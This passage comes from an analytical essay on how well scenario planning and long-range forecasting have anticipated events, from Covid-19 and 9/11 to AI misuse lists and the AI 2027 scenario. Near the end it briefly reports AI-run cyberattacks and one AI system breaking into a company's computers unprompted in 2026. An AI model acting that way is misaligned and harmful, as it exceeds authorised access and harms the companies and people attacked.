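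Dividing each probability by the total, 1.5, only partly corrects the problem. The law now gets 40% and its absence 60%, which adds up to 100%. But the law's probability is still twice the analyst's original estimate, mainly because she wrote four stories with a law and only two without one. If she had written two with a law and four without, the same method could have produced a much lower figure.

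But the original 20% may have been too low. If the analyst had overlooked a likely route to a licence law, the stories would have corrected a mistake. A total above 100% proves that at least one estimate is too high, but not which one. To find out whether scenario thinking makes estimates better or worse on average, researchers have to compare the estimates with what happens.

### Scenario training against probability training

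*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports this comparison from a tournament that Tetlock's team won. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Three groups had no training, three had scenario training and three had probability training. In each training condition, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25.

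Each training course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock had found. The probability course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources and to beware of overconfidence.

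The researchers used Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who says an event is 90% likely scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 whatever happens. In the first year, 85 questions closed, including one on whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012.

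People with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were larger than chance would usually produce, although the difference between the two kinds of training was less certain (p = 0.026). For questions that stayed open at least a month, Mellers and colleagues give separate scores for forecasts made at different times. The following table shows these scores averaged over the three ways of working.

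| Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training reduced the average score by about 9% in the first week, but by only 1% to 2% later. Probability training reduced it by 11% to 14% throughout. The decline in scenario training's effect would make sense if imagining alternatives helps most before much news has arrived. But score gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between groups could easily be due to chance, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

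The experiment is good evidence that a short course in scenario thinking need not harm people's forecasts. It doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier result, because the course warned people about the error he had found and his experts had no such warning. The experiment also didn't test scenario workshops, where people spend days writing vivid stories that might influence them more than a list of tips. In the second year the researchers kept probability training, the more effective course, and dropped scenario training.

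Working in a team made a larger difference than either course. In the middle two weeks, untrained forecasters scored 0.40 alone and 0.33 in teams, while forecasters with probability training who worked alone scored 0.36. Team members had also received advice on how to work together, so discussion may not explain the whole difference. Scenario workshops are also group discussions, so a workshop that improves people's judgement may do so because colleagues shared what they knew. They might have learned as much from discussing the subject for a day without writing any scenarios.

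### Overconfidence about the future

People often cite reducing overconfidence as a reason for using scenarios, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on scenario planning. When researchers asked people for a range that they were 98% certain contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, according to Slovic and colleagues. Experts did no better in one case, in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

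A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, so a scenario about a different future might offset people's overconfidence in the one they already expect. This works only if the two errors are about the same size. Scenarios might also lead people to give wider ranges in their forecasts, but people can widen a range without knowing more, and a wider range is better only if it contains the true value more often.

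Because detailed stories are persuasive, they could also bias decisions. If a scenario makes an investment look better just because it would be useful in that one future, whoever chooses the scenarios can influence the decision without adding any evidence. An organisation that reads only one AI scenario, such as one in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research, might shift its budget towards preparing for that scenario just because it hasn't read any others.

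### What 52 studies measured

RAND researchers reviewed 52 academic and policy studies that evaluated scenario planning, in a report for the European Environment Agency. They found "little compelling evidence" for the significant benefits that people often claim. Scenario practitioners had suggested some of the studies, and they had no obvious reason to leave out favourable results.

Only one of the 52 studies concretely measured the effect of scenarios on an organisation's performance. It covered water companies and information technology consultancies in Britain, and found that those using scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. It is unclear whether the scenarios caused this. A profitable company can more easily afford a planning department, and good managers might both earn higher profits and like using scenarios.

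Other favourable results are based on participants' self-ratings. In one study, participants in a scenario project rated their own skills in communication and strategic conversation more highly. They may have been right, but people who have just spent several days on an exercise have reasons to believe it was worthwhile, so their ratings alone don't show that their skills improved.

A series of workshops at a Californian water agency provides somewhat stronger evidence. Managers and others with an interest in the water supply worked with decision aids that included climate change scenarios. They came to understand the challenges better, and their views on how to respond shifted. Such a shift is more informative than satisfaction because it can affect what the agency builds. But it doesn't show that the new views were more accurate, or that the scenarios did more than an ordinary briefing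 on climate change would have.

The review also cites evidence that many scenario exercises leave out surprises. In 1999, a commission on American national security examined 20 earlier scenario studies and found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns. In a comparison of 22 scenario studies, only 11 included any sudden break with existing trends. Ten of those 11 used intuitive rather than formal methods, and no study based on a computer model included a surprise. Critics cited in the review say the usual two-driver grid excludes combinations that look paradoxical, and suggest building scenarios up from individual trends instead.

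Even if a surprising scenario makes it into the set, it may have no effect. One study of the private sector found that managers may reject a scenario that presents a threat without a workable response, as happened with one of Shell's early sets of scenarios. This is a particular problem for AI scenarios that end in catastrophe, because officials have little reason to keep reading a story in which every possible action fails, however plausible it is.

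Planners can also disagree about what their own scenarios mean. A study of a Dutch planning institute found that staff held three contradictory interpretations of the scenario axes they were using. They carried on without agreeing and published several documents that treated the axes differently. A satisfaction survey might have missed this disagreement, since each person could have been happy with a different version of the exercise.

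### The planners' reply

Scenario planners can reply to much of this evidence that they never set out to improve probability estimates. According to *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021), they hold that there are too many possible futures to calculate odds for, so people can judge a future only by whether it is plausible. *Comparing Political Futures*, a discussion of scenarios in the study of world regions, similarly notes that scenario planning avoids the debate over prediction by offering several potential futures instead of a forecast. On this view, scenarios are meant to widen attention and are especially useful when the past is a poor guide. Kahn, who helped develop the method, said they provide "ersatz experience" (Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020).

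The reply deals fairly well with the forecasting tournament. Each question had a fixed list of outcomes, so forecasters gained nothing by thinking of others. The tournament therefore could not measure that skill, which is the one scenario planners most want to teach. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise argues that open-ended methods such as scenarios and war games generally help more with identifying possibilities than with comparing their probabilities.

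The argument that planners can avoid assigning probabilities is less convincing as an answer to Tetlock's scenario experiments, because the organisation still has to decide which scenarios to spend money on. If detailed stories make every outcome seem likelier, the futures with the most stories will tend to get more than their share of that money. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), which favours thinking in possibilities, accepts that this avoids some errors of probabilistic thinking but leaves many others. It warns against fixating on particular scenarios and against exotic or emotionally charged ones.

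The car experiment is relevant to the reply because it is about attention. It partly supports the planners, since people gave a cause much more weight when it had its own branch. A scenario about a neglected danger should therefore make readers take that danger more seriously. But people barely noticed when branches were missing, and they put even more weight on the branches that remained. Similarly, a set of four AI scenarios could draw attention to the futures it describes while making everything else easier to forget. Reviews of actual scenario studies suggest that this is a practical problem, as about half the studies in one comparison had no surprises.

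None of these experiments tested whether a scenario workshop increased the number of important possibilities people could name by more than an ordinary discussion of the same length. The planners' central claim is therefore plausible but largely untested. The Californian workshops suggest that scenarios can change people's views on what to do, but they don't show that scenarios help people find possibilities everyone had overlooked.

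*Integrated strategic forecasting* describes a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus that combines scenario writing with forecasting. Planners first write scenarios and break them down, and a crowd of forecasters then assigns probabilities to narrow, carefully worded questions. This lets planners imagine freely while the estimates come from people who have not spent days on the stories. The estimates would still depend on how planners divide up the future. Planners could check for this by giving two groups of forecasters different divisions of the same possibilities, each with a category for everything else. If one group gave "a licence law" 20% as a single outcome, but the other gave four routes to it probabilities that add up to 60%, the planners would know not to rely on either number yet.

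## Whether earlier foresight anticipated major surprises

Planners who say that scenarios widen people's attention can often point to a document that seems to describe a disaster before it happened. Such documents exist for the Covid-19 pandemic and the September 11 attacks. How much credit they deserve depends on whether the threat was absent from the document, named, described or acted on.

Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, argue that anyone reviewing a failure should ask who was surprised, in what way and when. An analyst who expected a known enemy to attack may be surprised only by the place and the means, while the same attack may completely surprise a minister who never read the analysis.

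### Britain's two disease scenarios

Before 2020 the British government kept a classified assessment of national risks and published a shorter version. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) lists pandemic influenza and emerging infectious disease as separate risks. For each, officials wrote a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", a demanding but plausible version of the event, and planned for it.

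In the 2019 influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and 820,000 people died. The Covid-19 Inquiry has since released the other 2019 scenario, the Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024). It describes a new respiratory coronavirus that starts in another country and reaches Britain before anyone has identified it. The scenario resembles Covid-19, but the officials expected most cases to be returning travellers, their families and close contacts, with some spread to health workers. They estimated 200 deaths, whereas Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

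The British government had a scenario for a coronavirus that killed 200 people and one for an influenza that killed 820,000, but none for a coronavirus that killed hundreds of thousands. The Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The figure of 200 deaths had a weak basis. In 2013 the department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised that an outbreak like the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003 was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. Officials used SARS as their only model anyway. They also assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, whereas the influenza scenario took no account of countermeasures, so the two death tolls were not comparable.

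Those death tolls largely determined the priorities. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year and the worst-case deaths at 750,000. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year. Even if officials had thought the coronavirus outbreak was certain, its 200 deaths would have been less than 1% of that.

Hallett and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, both recommend giving less weight to likelihood. Planning for some unlikely events is sensible, but the department's main mistake here was its estimate of impact, which was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. It put the chance of the coronavirus outbreak it assessed at between 0.5% and 5%, close to the figure for influenza.

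Grading the parts of the event separately shows how a document can seem prescient and still leave a country unprepared.

| Part of the event | In British plans and exercises before 2020 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that overwhelms hospitals | Influenza plan and stockpiles | Acted on, for influenza |
| A new coronavirus arriving from abroad | 2019 risk assessment | Described |
| A coronavirus spreading through the whole population | No scenario | Absent |
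| Quarantine for large numbers of people | Discussed in a 2016 exercise | Named |
| Economic damage from a lockdown | No assessment | Absent |

The key mechanism was sustained spread among people with no link to travel or hospitals. The risk assessment gets only the grade "named" under the strict standard.

Some witnesses told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She was writing with hindsight, but some evidence from before 2020 supports her. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to a list of research priorities that already included SARS and MERS. Disease X was a placeholder for an unknown germ that might cause the next pandemic.

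Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessment, gave a better defence, saying that nobody could plan for everything, that the system was meant to build capabilities that people could adapt quickly, and that her unit lacked the staff to write several pandemic scenarios. This is a reasonable way to run a risk register, provided that the capabilities exist. Britain had no testing or contact tracing system that it could expand to cover a pandemic, and had to build one during the emergency.

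### What the exercises found

In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a large MERS outbreak in England. The simulated outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed restricting the movement of exposed people without symptoms and using hotels for isolation.

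The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign them to people but never did. Officials partly completed some of the actions, but they did not write the South Korea paper or plan for quarantine. The association that represents local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

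Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much bigger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. They dealt with a simulated influenza pandemic that had caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths, and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. But the simulation began in the seventh week, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody could practise stopping it.

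A committee of ministers agreed in February 2017 that officials should consider more radical ways to limit transmission. The board set up to do the follow-up work left this out of its plan and did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

In June 2003, after Britain's first SARS case, an exercise called Shipshape had already drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment and care homes. Later risk assessments stated that a national plan for SARS existed. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and is not satisfied that one ever existed.

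British foresight failed on Covid-19 in two ways. The risk assessment described the right kind of virus but got the scale wrong. The exercises identified several of the right measures, but the failure was in acting on them. More imaginative scenarios might have corrected the first failure, but they would not have ensured that anyone carried out the 12 actions from Exercise Alice.

South Korea and Taiwan show that a government could act on the same information. After MERS, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan drew on its experience of SARS in a similar way. Both had suffered serious outbreaks, while Britain had one confirmed SARS case and no onward spread. South Korea and Taiwan may have prepared more because of those outbreaks than because they had better foresight.

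The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) now includes the previously missing scenario, a pandemic caused by an unknown germ. It rates the likelihood at 5–25% and the impact as catastrophic.

### September 11 and the failure of imagination

Singapore's planners blamed scenario planning for failing to anticipate the September 11 attacks, but several American documents had come fairly close. In September 1999, a national security commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that attacks would probably kill Americans on American soil, possibly in large numbers. The commission connected this danger mainly with weapons of mass destruction and did not describe the method used on September 11.

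The same month, the Library of Congress prepared a more specific report for the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies. Its author, Rex Hudson, suggested that al-Qaeda suicide bombers could crash an aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon, the CIA's headquarters or the White House. He correctly identified the group, the basic method and one of the actual targets, though the hijackers used airliners loaded with fuel instead of explosives. His idea was also one of several forms of retaliation he suggested in a long study of why people become terrorists.

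Officials had considered similar attacks before September 11, 2001. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners considered simulating a hijacked airliner crashing into the Pentagon, but they dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the main exercise. In 1999 aviation security analysts considered a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely, because they assumed that al-Qaeda would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which dead hijackers could not do.

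The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up to investigate the attacks, knew about most of these examples and listed them in its 2004 report. It still concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination", because the ideas had stayed with scattered individuals and nobody had the job of working out what each one implied.

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies developed a routine for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts imagined how an enemy might attack, listed the warning signs, and told collectors to look for them, while others prepared defences. The 9/11 Commission Report found that the agencies had hardly tried this routine against al-Qaeda, so the routine itself had not failed. An analyst who worked through an attack by airliner would soon have seen that the terrorists needed someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training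 would then have been an obvious sign to watch for.

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters about suspicious students at flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience and was paying to train on a jumbo jet simulator. Without a scenario that made flight training significant, neither report stood out from the thousands of others.

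Critics reply that the agencies already had the information they needed and handled it badly. By early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa, and that an associate of his had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have the two men watchlisted until late August 2001, and both took part in the attacks. Watchlisting them did not require anyone to foresee that airliners would be used as weapons. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, and blames the agencies' structure, incentives and culture for most of the missed chances.

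Zegart's count depends on hindsight, since an analyst in 2001 could not know which reports belonged to the plot. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962, writing about Pearl Harbor, that the true signals are easy to pick out from the noise once the attack has happened. Her argument weakens the case that analysts should have understood the flight school reports, but it does much less to excuse the watchlist delay, since adding known suspects to the list was routine.

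The commissioners also blamed policy, capabilities and management, so the two sides are closer than the phrase "failure of imagination" suggests. Earlier foresight had described parts of the attack, but no one made it a priority to turn those descriptions into signs to watch for. The other main failure was in following up on people the CIA had already identified.

According to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting methods, some of the planning the US Coast Guard did in a 1998 scenario exercise allowed it to adapt rapidly after September 11. If so, the exercise was useful even if none of its scenarios included the attacks, and counting correct predictions would miss that benefit.

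### Seven editions of *Global Trends*

The National Intelligence Council has published *Global Trends*, a report on the next 15 to 20 years, about every four years since 1997. The series covers so many possible changes that a reader can find an early mention of almost any major event, but these mentions vary greatly in quality.

The November 2008 edition described a pandemic of a new and highly transmissible respiratory illness, which would probably begin where many people live close to animals, as in parts of China and South-East Asia. It named a strain of bird flu as the most likely cause but also mentioned the SARS coronavirus. Poor monitoring would delay the discovery of the illness, and travellers without symptoms would carry it to other continents despite travel restrictions. This passage earns the grade "described", which the British assessment did not reach 11 years later. The January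 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 reduced travel and slowed world trade. More than a million Americans died of Covid-19, so the description did not lead to adequate preparation.

Other mentions were weaker. The December 2000 edition predicted, nine months before September 11, that terrorists would aim increasingly for mass casualties, but it did not say how they would attack. It also described a long American economic downturn that could hurt the rest of the world, and suggested that the cause would be a loss of foreign confidence in a country with a large trade deficit and low savings. The 2008 crisis began instead with bad mortgage loans and the banks that had invested in them. A government preparing for the downturn in the report would have watched the trade figures and might never have looked at the mortgage market.

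The December 2004 edition included a fictional letter about a new caliphate, and the Islamic State group declared one in 2014. The fictional caliph was a spiritual leader with followers in many countries, whereas the Islamic State was an army that seized cities. The 2008 edition included a scenario, set around 2021, in which China and India came into conflict over energy supplies. Chinese and Indian soldiers did fight in 2020, but over their shared border.

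No one seems to have published a count of how many warnings in the series failed to come true, so its precision is unknown. Many would be hard to score. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed earlier editions in *Foreign Policy* in 2012 and complained that statements about what "could" happen are almost impossible to prove wrong. They also found that the forecasts tended to project the conventional wisdom of their time into the future. They suggested adding numerical probabilities and shorter-term questions whose answers would show which long-term future was becoming more likely.

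The council had also commissioned an academic review of the first four editions. The reviewers found that *Global Trends* had usually been right about the direction of change, such as China's rise, but had underestimated its speed. They also wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks. Both reviews suggest that the series is better at extending trends than at finding surprises, although the pandemic passage is a clear exception. Even when the series described a danger well, its format did not require any official to respond.

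### What starting from a surprise hides

All these records were chosen with hindsight. Someone who knows that a pandemic happened can search old reports for the word "pandemic" and will probably find it. The same reports contain many warnings that nobody looks up because nothing came of them. The searcher therefore learns something about sensitivity (the share of events that were anticipated) for a few famous events, but almost nothing about precision (the share of warnings that came true).

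Because inquiries examine failures, they also make neglected warnings look more typical than they are. A search that starts from disasters will nearly always find a warning that nobody acted on. If officials act on a warning and prevent a disaster, no commission investigates. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 led to only three cases in Britain, with no onward spread, after officials had introduced airport screening and contact tracing. Hallett counts the response as a success, but it would not appear on a list of major surprises.

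Apparent false alarms affect later decisions too. Britain prepared for a severe influenza pandemic, but the swine flu of 2009–2010 was mild for most people. Much of the stockpiled vaccine and protective equipment went unused. Hallett thinks this gave the government a false sense of security. Officials might equally have decided that preparing was a waste of money. An account of Covid-19 that starts in 2019 would leave this out.

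A fairer test fixes a list of candidates first and then scores every forecast about them, including those about events that never happened.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, came close to such a test. In 1988 they asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether 40 borders or states would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

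The researchers chose questions that they thought gave forecasters a fair chance. Change had to be uncommon but not extremely rare, and they left out countries such as Iceland that nobody suspected of wanting nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change.

The Brier scores here run from 0 (perfect) to 1, rather than to 2. For nuclear forecasts over 25 years, specialists scored 0.05 and other forecasters 0.08. Always predicting no change would have scored 0.12, and giving every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.10. On borders, specialists and others both scored 0.15, slightly better than the 0.17 from using the base rate.

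Tetlock and colleagues report Brier scores, which do not distinguish missed events from false alarms, but they also count the forecasts above and below 50%. If every forecast above 50% is treated as a warning, precision and sensitivity can be calculated from those counts. The table combines the three time spans.

| Forecasters | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 77% (51 of 66) | 74% (51 of 69) |
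| Others, on nuclear weapons | 55% (46 of 83) | 41% (46 of 111) |
| Border specialists | 76% (56 of 74) | 37% (56 of 152) |
| Others, on borders | 73% (110 of 151) | 34% (110 of 324) |

The nuclear specialists gave more correct warnings and fewer false ones than everyone else. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that nationalism there would outweigh sanctions, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. This forecast counts as describing the mechanism under the standard applied to the disaster documents.

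When forecasters warned that a border would change, they were right about three-quarters of the time, but they gave no warning of most of the changes that happened. Specialist knowledge made almost no difference.

The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' success depends on those three cases. Only 15 nuclear specialists took part, and they spent about a minute on each country. Even border changes can be scored in different ways. Indonesia was on the list of possible secessions, and East Timor left it after a vote in 1999, but the researchers did not count Indonesia among the nine changes.

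Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. Forecasts that were accurate in one period can be much less accurate in a harder one. fp21 describes a statistical model, built for a CIA task force, that correctly identified 86% of cases of political instability between 1995 and 2004. When researchers applied it to the next ten years, it identified 35%.

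The study's results on nuclear war matter most for the search for neglected scenarios. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. One outcome cannot show which group was closer to the true risk, and neither can the specialists' skill at predicting who would build a bomb. The answer scale made the comparison harder because it had no options between 0 and 10%. Forecasters had to round small risks up or down, and 65% of all the answers about weapons and borders were zero.

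### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested forecasts on a subject closer to AI. They took 81 statements about land warfare technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated how fully each statement had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). A technology counted if any developed country had a tested system, an experimental system in use, or a system for sale.

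The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems, averaged 0.87. Those about physical technology, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80% correct for computers and communications but less than 50% for other fields. Its author suggested that computing had already shown steady trends in cost and performance that forecasters could extend. That is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI capabilities, though steady trends are also what people are least likely to overlook.

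The method was generous in several ways. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if it came true at any time up to 2020. In another study they cite, forecasts had to get the date roughly right, and only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti also removed vague statements and rewrote cautious ones, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". There is no base rate, because nobody scored a comparable list of technologies that the five works did not forecast.

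Some of the forecasts also contradicted each other. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft by 2020, and another was that no such gun would be available on the ground or in the air. An army could not have used these two forecasts to decide whether to prepare for such a gun.

The assessors judged only whether a technology existed, not how it would change a war. A forecast that swarms of armed drones will be able to destroy many ground targets can be correct without helping an army work out how to defend its supply lines against them. Even if all 81 statements were correct, many would count only as "named" on the grades of anticipation.

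Kott and Perconti consider it their most serious limitation that they did not look for technologies that appeared without a forecast. Their figure of 0.76 therefore measures precision, and the sensitivity is unknown. To measure sensitivity, someone would have to list the weapons that mattered by 2020 and search the same five works for each one.

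## How AI scenarios have fared against events

AI scenarios have had far less time to come true than the military forecasts of the 1990s, and people have checked only a handful of them against events. The oldest with enough detail to check are lists of ways to misuse AI. Stories about how AI as a whole would develop came later, and their authors and readers have checked some of them line by line.

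### Two lists of misuse

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered threats to computer systems, physical safety and politics over about the next five years. In 2020 Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London published *AI-enabled future crime*. They had held a two-day workshop where people from universities, the police, government and business ranked some 20 possible crimes by how much they would harm victims, how much criminals would profit, how easy they would be to commit and how hard they would be to stop.

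| Threat | 2018 report | 2020 ranking | Events since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked video or audio of a real person | Listed | High | Fraudsters used a faked video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024 |
| Largely automated hacking | Listed | Medium | AI did most of the work in several attacks in 2025 and 2026 |
| Propaganda written by AI | Listed | High | Used in influence operations, with unclear effect |
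| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Listed | High | No known attack |

Hacking is the clearest success. The 2018 report described AI that chooses targets, avoids detection and adapts when the target responds. In *Fortune*, Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. A Chinese state group had used Anthropic's model Claude for 80–90% of the work, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a commentary on AI incidents. Another attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, and stole hundreds of millions of records. The 2018 scenario therefore earns the grade "described", although the large attacks came more than seven years after the report instead of within five.

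The 2020 workshop ranked this kind of attack below driverless cars used as weapons, which no attacker seems to have tried. The participants were looking further ahead than 2026, so their ranking may still prove right, but a police force that had followed it would have spent money on the wrong threat first.

The categories in both lists have held up well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted over eight months, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance and fraud. The 2018 report had discussed all of these. These kinds of misuse are also much older than AI, and anyone who adds "with AI" to a list of familiar crimes will be right about many of them. The four threats in the table were chosen with knowledge of what happened, so they can't be used to measure either list's precision.

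Both lists were about people who use AI to do harm, so they did not cover an AI system breaking into a company's computers without being asked to, as one did in the summer of 2026.

### A story about the years 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a plausible account of 2022, asked what would follow from it in 2023, and continued year by year to 2026.

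In 2025 a reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and judged each one. The reader spent about an hour on this, relying mostly on intuition and occasionally searching the web.

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions judged | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

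The last column adds up the yearly figures, which show that 19 of the 35 predictions (54%) were right. The reader's published totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong would bring the total to only 33. The share of predictions that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before.

Some of the judgements could easily have been different. The essay predicted that excitement about AI would start to fade in 2024. The reader marked this as wrong, but another reader thought it was exactly right. The first reader also praised the essay's prediction of how much computing power the largest training run in 2024 would use, but cited a model that had used only about a fourteenth of that amount. Someone then pointed out a better example, which had used 60% of it. Changing one verdict moves the share of correct predictions by about three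 percentage points, so 54% is a rough figure.

Kokotajlo reviewed his essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The essay was most accurate about how language models would develop. He expected models to write "notes to self" before answering, which developers now call chain of thought, and several AI agents to divide up a task and check each other's work. He predicted that by 2025 making models bigger would have gone out of fashion and developers would be letting them run for longer, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also foresaw the dispute between the United States and China over chip exports, but put it in 2024 instead of 2022.

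Chip factories took longer to build than he expected, so the chip shortage did not ease in 2024. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots in 2026, but the number was already in the billions.

He correctly predicted when capable AI agents would arrive but was wrong about how developers would train them. He thought agents would come from training language models to play games, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. Developers instead trained them on programming, mathematics and web research. Anyone who had used the essay to decide which research to watch would have followed the wrong laboratories. By the strict grade, the essay named AI agents but missed part of the mechanism.

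The essay's largest miss was its forecast about propaganda. In the essay, political groups use AI to persuade and censor until liberals and conservatives have separate internets by 2026. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong, though he doesn't rule out influence that nobody has detected. Collier notes that many other people expected the same thing in 2021, including some who were sceptical about AI in general, and the 2018 and 2020 lists both included it. The scenario was therefore not neglected, and its effect so far seems smaller than people feared.

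The interview offers some evidence that writing scenarios helps people notice things. Kokotajlo says he didn't wonder how chatbots would talk about their own feelings, or how companies would train them to answer, until his story reached the point where users would ask. Companies have since had to decide this, and have made different choices. This is a single recollection by the author, but the experiments on scenario workshops lack evidence of this kind.

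### The first year of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) applied the same method to a much more dramatic period. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues' stated aim was predictive accuracy. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

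*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the 2025 part of the AI 2027 scenario with events. It calculates a pace for each measurable prediction, where 100% means the real figure kept up with the scenario and 50% means it moved half as fast.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
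| Leading developer's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading developer reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project's headline figure is that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but this depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave 58–66%, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project explains in a footnote that it averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would dominate if all predictions had equal weight.

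To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the seven computing predictions averaged a pace of 100% and the other eight averaged 50%. The mean of all 15 would be (7 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ 15, or 73%. If computing were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 50%, the mean would be 60%.

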